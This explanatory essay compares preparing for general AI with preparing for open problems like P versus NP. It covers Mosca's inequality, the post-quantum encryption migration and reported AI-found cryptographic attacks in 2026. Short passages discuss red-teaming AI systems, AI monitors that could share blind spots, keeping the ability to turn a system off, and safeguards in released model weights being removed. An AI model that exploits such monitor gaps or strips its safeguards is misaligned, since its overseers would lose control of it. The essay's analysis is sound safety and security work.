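Preparing for AI is only partly like preparing for an open problem to be solved. In both cases nobody knows when it will happen, and preparation has to start early because it takes years. But an open problem has an agreed statement and a solution that others can check, and general AI has neither. The clearest example of preparing for a solution is replacing encryption before anyone can break it. That work is now also part of preparing for AI, because AI systems may find a way to break the encryption.

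### The 2010 comparison

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a 100-page proof that P ≠ NP. Aaronson was so sure it was wrong that he offered to add $200,000 of his own money to the prize if the proof was correct. Experts soon found serious flaws. Meanwhile, contributors to an online forum argued about whether proving P ≠ NP was harder than building a general AI.

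One commenter thought AI was at least as hard as an open problem in mathematics. To this commenter, useful quantum computers, artificial vision and the repair of spinal cord injuries all seemed easier than general AI, yet decades away. The commenter expected mathematicians to need more than another century to settle some famous conjectures, and compared AI to tasks that mathematicians consider hopeless, such as classifying all groups (the structures that describe symmetry).

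Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, replied that natural selection had already produced a general intelligence by accident, whereas nobody knew whether a proof of P ≠ NP existed. He wouldn't have been too surprised if finding the proof was harder for unaided human minds than building a safe AI. He then emailed Aaronson, who reportedly thought that the proof was easier or would come first. Another participant found it striking that each thought the other's problem was harder, because people usually overrate the difficulty of the problems they know best.

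Human brains show that intelligence is physically possible, but not that it is easy to produce. Even if evolution produced it on only one planet in 10^20, anyone discussing the question would live on that planet. Some commenters replied that octopuses and ravens are clever too, although their ancestors separated from ours long ago. This suggests that evolution can reach an octopus's level of intelligence fairly easily, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to get from there to human reasoning.

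Another commenter hoped someone would settle P versus NP before AI arrived, because they thought runaway self-improvement was much more plausible if many complexity classes turned out to be equal. That link is weak, since complexity classes don't determine how quickly an AI could improve itself.

By early December 2026 nobody had proved P ≠ NP, and whether general AI existed depended on the definition. Yudkowsky's comparison concerned unaided human minds, and it may never get a fair test because AI will probably help with any proof of P ≠ NP. AI models have since proved VP ≠ VNP, which, according to Aaronson, complexity theorists had regarded as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

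The 2010 exchange was about difficulty and timing. The computer scientist Richard Lipton addressed preparation more directly when he pointed out that the two possible answers to a conjecture may have very different consequences. A proof that P ≠ NP would require almost no preparation, but a fast algorithm for NP would break most codes. In *P=NP and Bitcoin*, Lipton suggests that the most valuable work may be to try hard to prove the answer one does not want, and hope to fail. A reader objected that anyone who found a break could not profit from it, because Bitcoin would lose its value as soon as anyone noticed. The reply on the blog was that the value of such work lies in greater assurance that no break will happen.

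People who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour work on the same principle. They try to make a system cause harm and hope to fail. Their failure is stronger evidence that the system is safe if they tried hard.

### How long do conjectures stay open?

Famous problems have often stayed open for longer than a human lifetime, as these examples show.

| Question | Posed | Answered | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
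| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1637 | 1994 | 357 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 2026, by a mathematician using AI (under review) | 167 |
| Four colour theorem | 1852 | 1976 | 124 |
| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 2003 | 99 |
| VP ≠ VNP | 1979 | 2026, by AI (machine-checked) | 47 |
| Exponential time hypothesis | 1999 | 2026, refuted by AI (machine-checked) | 27 |
| P versus NP | 1971 | Still open | 55 so far |

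These problems are unrepresentative, because most conjectures settled within a few months never become famous, and a list of solved problems leaves out those still open. Without other information, a rough rule is that a problem open for 55 years has an even chance of staying open for at least another 55.

AI has made such rules unreliable. Suppose a typical well-known problem has an even chance of being solved within a century. In one month, people would solve about 1 in 1,700 such problems, or two or three out of 4,000. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed that its model had solved roughly 400 of the 4,000 it tried. Some of the claims may fail, and the problems were not a random sample, but 400 is more than a hundred times the number expected at that rate.

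Even specialists had little warning of particular results. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recounts that someone at a dinner on 19 November asked him whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and the next morning he woke to news of the claimed proof. An AI had already proved a weaker version, which was a sign. But partial progress does not show when the rest will follow, and on many problems it has stopped for decades.

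### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have a simple way to decide when to start preparing for a break. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed it as an inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some data will be readable while it is still sensitive.

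For example, suppose a hospital's messages must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption takes 8 years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in 12 years. The last message under the old system goes out in year 8 and must stay secret until year 18. An attacker can read it from year 12, so it is exposed for 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 years. A message sent in year 5 is exposed for 3 years, and one sent before year 2 is not exposed.

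This assumes that an attacker copies the encrypted messages now and stores them until the encryption is broken. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the US National Security Agency (NSA) as saying that adversaries are already doing so.

If the hospital finished the replacement in two years instead of eight, none of its new messages would be exposed. But if messages had to stay secret for 30 years, even one sent today would be exposed for 18 of those years, and no replacement could protect copies an attacker already had.

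If the break came earlier, in year 5, attackers could read new messages immediately for three years, until the hospital finished the replacement. They could also forge digital signatures. A signature used to log in only has to resist forgery until the computer has checked it, so x is close to zero and the danger arises only if y is greater than z. Protecting signatures is therefore often less urgent than protecting secrets, although signatures on contracts or long-lived equipment may need to resist forgery for decades.

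Nobody knows z, but the inequality is still useful with probabilities. Suppose the chance of a break is 3% each year. There is then a 42% chance that the break comes within 18 years, before the hospital's last message under the old system stops being sensitive. If the hospital could finish in four years, that period would shrink to 14 years and the chance to 35%.

Most estimates of z used to depend on progress in quantum computers, which outsiders can partly follow. An AI could discover a better attack without a new kind of machine, so z could fall suddenly without any visible sign.

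### Replacing the old encryption

Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm threatens RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography and other widely used systems. Their replacements are called post-quantum cryptography. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first post-quantum standards in 2024.

According to MeriTalk, the White House budget office in June 2026 gave federal agencies until the end of 2030 to switch their most important systems to post-quantum methods for agreeing on secret keys, and until the end of 2031 to do so for digital signatures. The remaining systems have until 2035. If data must stay secret for ten years, data sent under the old methods in late 2030 will be safe only if nobody breaks those methods before late 2040, and data sent in 2035 will be safe only if nobody breaks them before 2045.

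Those deadlines may soon move. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up immediately. Under the guidance, systems that cannot yet change may temporarily use larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. A day later NIST announced it would soon publish a faster timetable for withdrawing the old standards.

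The work is slow for practical reasons. Many organisations don't know which algorithms they use, and some will have to replace physical equipment, according to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026). Applications and devices often have their own encryption software, so their owners have to update each one separately. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, warns that a rushed migration could take important systems down. He fears an upgrade on the scale of the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing.

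There is also some doubt about the replacements. Anthropic's quantum attack of 30 November concerns the mathematics behind two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel, found the attack impractical at the key sizes in use. One reason, according to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), is that the attack gains its advantage as each component of the system gets larger. The standards keep that size fixed and add more components instead, so the advantage does not apply to them directly.

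CIRG expects the attack to improve, but still recommends migrating, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for a post-quantum standard, in about an hour on a single processor core. Anyone who had combined SIKE with an elliptic-curve scheme would still have been protected against ordinary computers.

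### The alarm of November 2026

The fears about encryption began when OpenAI released mathematical results in October that included nothing on cryptography. Aaronson wrote that, according to his sources, AI companies had begun discreetly testing whether their latest models could break important systems.

Axios reports that on 25 November he wrote that he was "virtually certain", based on several reliable sources, that laboratories were holding back cryptographic "bombshells". The Bank of England warned that month that advances in AI and quantum computing could endanger the cryptography that protects critical financial systems, but Axios does not report that the bank knew of any break.

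Two days later, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) said he had specific information about one forthcoming theoretical breakthrough, which would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard rumours of more dangerous results. He had no specific information about those results, but he took the rumours seriously because earlier ones about AI and mathematics had proved true.

Speculation grew over the weekend when an Anthropic security engineer posted a link to CIRG's website on 29 November, which many readers took as a hint. He then explained that it was not an announcement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The next day Anthropic published its attack, which matched Aaronson's description of a breakthrough without immediate danger.

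The best evidence of findings beyond Anthropic's published attack is the US agencies' joint statement of 2 December about discoveries by AI companies. The NSA and its two partner agencies consulted those companies in concluding that there was no immediate and widespread threat, so their assessment was not independent. Matishak and Martin found it unclear whether the statement referred to Anthropic's attack. The NSA wrote of several companies, and its guidance did not change the standards that Anthropic had studied, which suggests that the statement covered other findings as well.

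The claims about which algorithms are affected are much weaker. Soghoian lists three:

- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that the company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers.
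- The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the most common of these curves, was broken.

None of this is confirmation. Valsorda's inference relies on which algorithms the NSA told operators to remove, but none of them is currently approved for US national security systems, and the NSA doesn't say in its guidance that anyone has weakened them. The NSA also accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure, which suggests that it does not expect RSA of that size to fail soon. NIST named no algorithms in its statement of 3 December.

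Schneier also pointed out that cryptographers may call a system "broken" if an attack on it takes fewer steps than the designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out. The best published attacks on P-256 take about 2^128 steps, which would take a billion machines, each performing a billion steps a second, about ten trillion years. An attack that took 2^100 steps would be a major break, but it would still take the same machines 40,000 years. An attack that took 2^80 steps would take them two weeks.

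Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the government's encryption advisories. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. This advice is sensible even if every rumour is false, because encrypted data recorded now could be decrypted later, and migrating to new encryption is slow.

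### An agreed question and a checkable answer

P versus NP has an exact statement, so experts can agree on what would settle it and reject false claims. According to MIT Technology Review, a purported solution appeared on a respected journal's website in July 2021 because of an administrative error, but the problem stayed open.

A claim to have broken an encryption system is even easier to check. If someone says they have broken P-256, others can generate a public key and ask for the matching private key, which the claimant could produce without revealing the method. This test could settle the worst rumours about encryption, but it would not work for an attack that is faster than expected and still too slow to run.

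General AI has no comparable test, because people disagree about what counts as general AI. Governments and companies therefore can't plan for a single day on which the problem is solved. They can use narrower thresholds, but people can disagree about those too. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI progress is a number, yet in late 2026 the company and the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave different answers about whether it had been reached.

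Safety is harder to check than capability. A single dangerous output proves that an AI system can produce one, just as a single satisfying assignment proves that a formula can be satisfied. No comparably short piece of evidence shows that a large system will never produce a dangerous output. Many failed attempts to get one support that conclusion but don't prove it.

### Warning time and secrecy

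Cryptographers had an unusually long warning about quantum computers. Thirty years passed between Shor's algorithm and the first NIST post-quantum standards, and by then no one had built a machine large enough to run the algorithm against real keys. AI developers also get some warning, because abilities usually improve over several generations of models. But the newest models are often available only inside the companies that make them, so the public may learn of a new ability months after the developers do.

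The reasoning behind Mosca's inequality carries over to AI. When to start preparing depends on how the time needed compares with the time available, so preparation may have to start while the danger still seems distant. If a safeguard takes three years to design, test and require by law, and the ability it guards against arrives in two, there will be a year without protection. Model weights resemble recorded messages in that once a developer publishes them, or a thief copies them, nobody can recall every copy. Any safeguards built into those weights must then withstand removal methods that people invent later.

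A mathematician who solves a famous problem normally wants to publish, but someone who breaks a cipher has reasons not to, because publication would help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic gave its results on lattices (the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA) to several members of CIRG on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The panel could therefore publish its assessment on the same day as the papers, so outsiders received an independent judgement together with the evidence behind it.

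Soghoian understands that the people who know the details of the undisclosed findings have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Everyone else has only hints to help them decide how urgently to act. On 30 November, hours before Anthropic published its papers, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing.

AI companies have similar reasons to keep their progress secret, as Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's published study showed. Giving independent reviewers early access is a useful lesson from cryptography. But reviewers of an AI system have a harder task, because they must judge how it will behave as well as whether an argument is correct.

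### Whether there is a known remedy

The plan for protecting encryption from quantum computers works because there are other schemes to migrate to. Shor's algorithm exploits a particular mathematical structure, and cryptographers could look for problems that lack it. A fast algorithm for every problem in NP would be much worse, because it would also break the post-quantum replacements, and people would have to go back to sharing secret keys in advance. Almost nobody is preparing for that, because most experts think it very unlikely and the remedy would be extremely expensive.

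For advanced AI, no theorem shows which safeguards will fail, and there is no tested replacement that every developer could install by 2035. An official can give an agency a list of algorithms to remove, but no such list exists for the ways an AI system might cause harm. A deadline for adopting safeguards is less useful on its own, because researchers still have to find out which ones work.

Some habits from cryptography are useful even when no remedy is known. Agile systems let their owners replace one algorithm without rebuilding everything else, and AI operators can likewise make sure they can switch models or turn the system off. Combining protections also helps if no single failure defeats them all. Two encryption schemes based on different mathematics usually meet this condition, but two AI monitors trained on similar data may not, because they could miss the same problem.

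### When AI solves the problem

Yudkowsky and Aaronson treated AI and a proof of P ≠ NP as separate achievements that would arrive in some order. Now, whichever comes first affects when the other arrives. As AI gets better at mathematics, z in Mosca's inequality, the time until current encryption can be broken, may shrink, and the organisations replacing their encryption can't see how quickly. CBS News notes that attackers might also steal a new method from the laboratory that found it.

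AI can also help defenders. Three of the four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November increased confidence in unstructured lattices, an alternative that is slower but may offer fewer ways to attack it. CIRG used AI models to refine the attack and estimate the resources it would need. The panel also wants AI companies to report which systems their models tried to break, how much effort went into the attempts and which systems the models failed to break. Those reports would supply the kind of assurance Lipton had in mind, because a system's resistance to a strong model is better evidence of security than its resistance to a weak one.

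The answer to an open problem, such as whether P equals NP, also does not depend on who works on it or how well others have prepared. What AI does to society depends partly on which systems companies build, what they use them for and whom they allow to use them. Axios reports that some leading AI researchers, including people inside the laboratories, question whether certain future models should be released or even used internally. Organisations replacing their encryption can shorten only y, the time the replacement takes, whereas AI companies can also give everyone more time by delaying a model.
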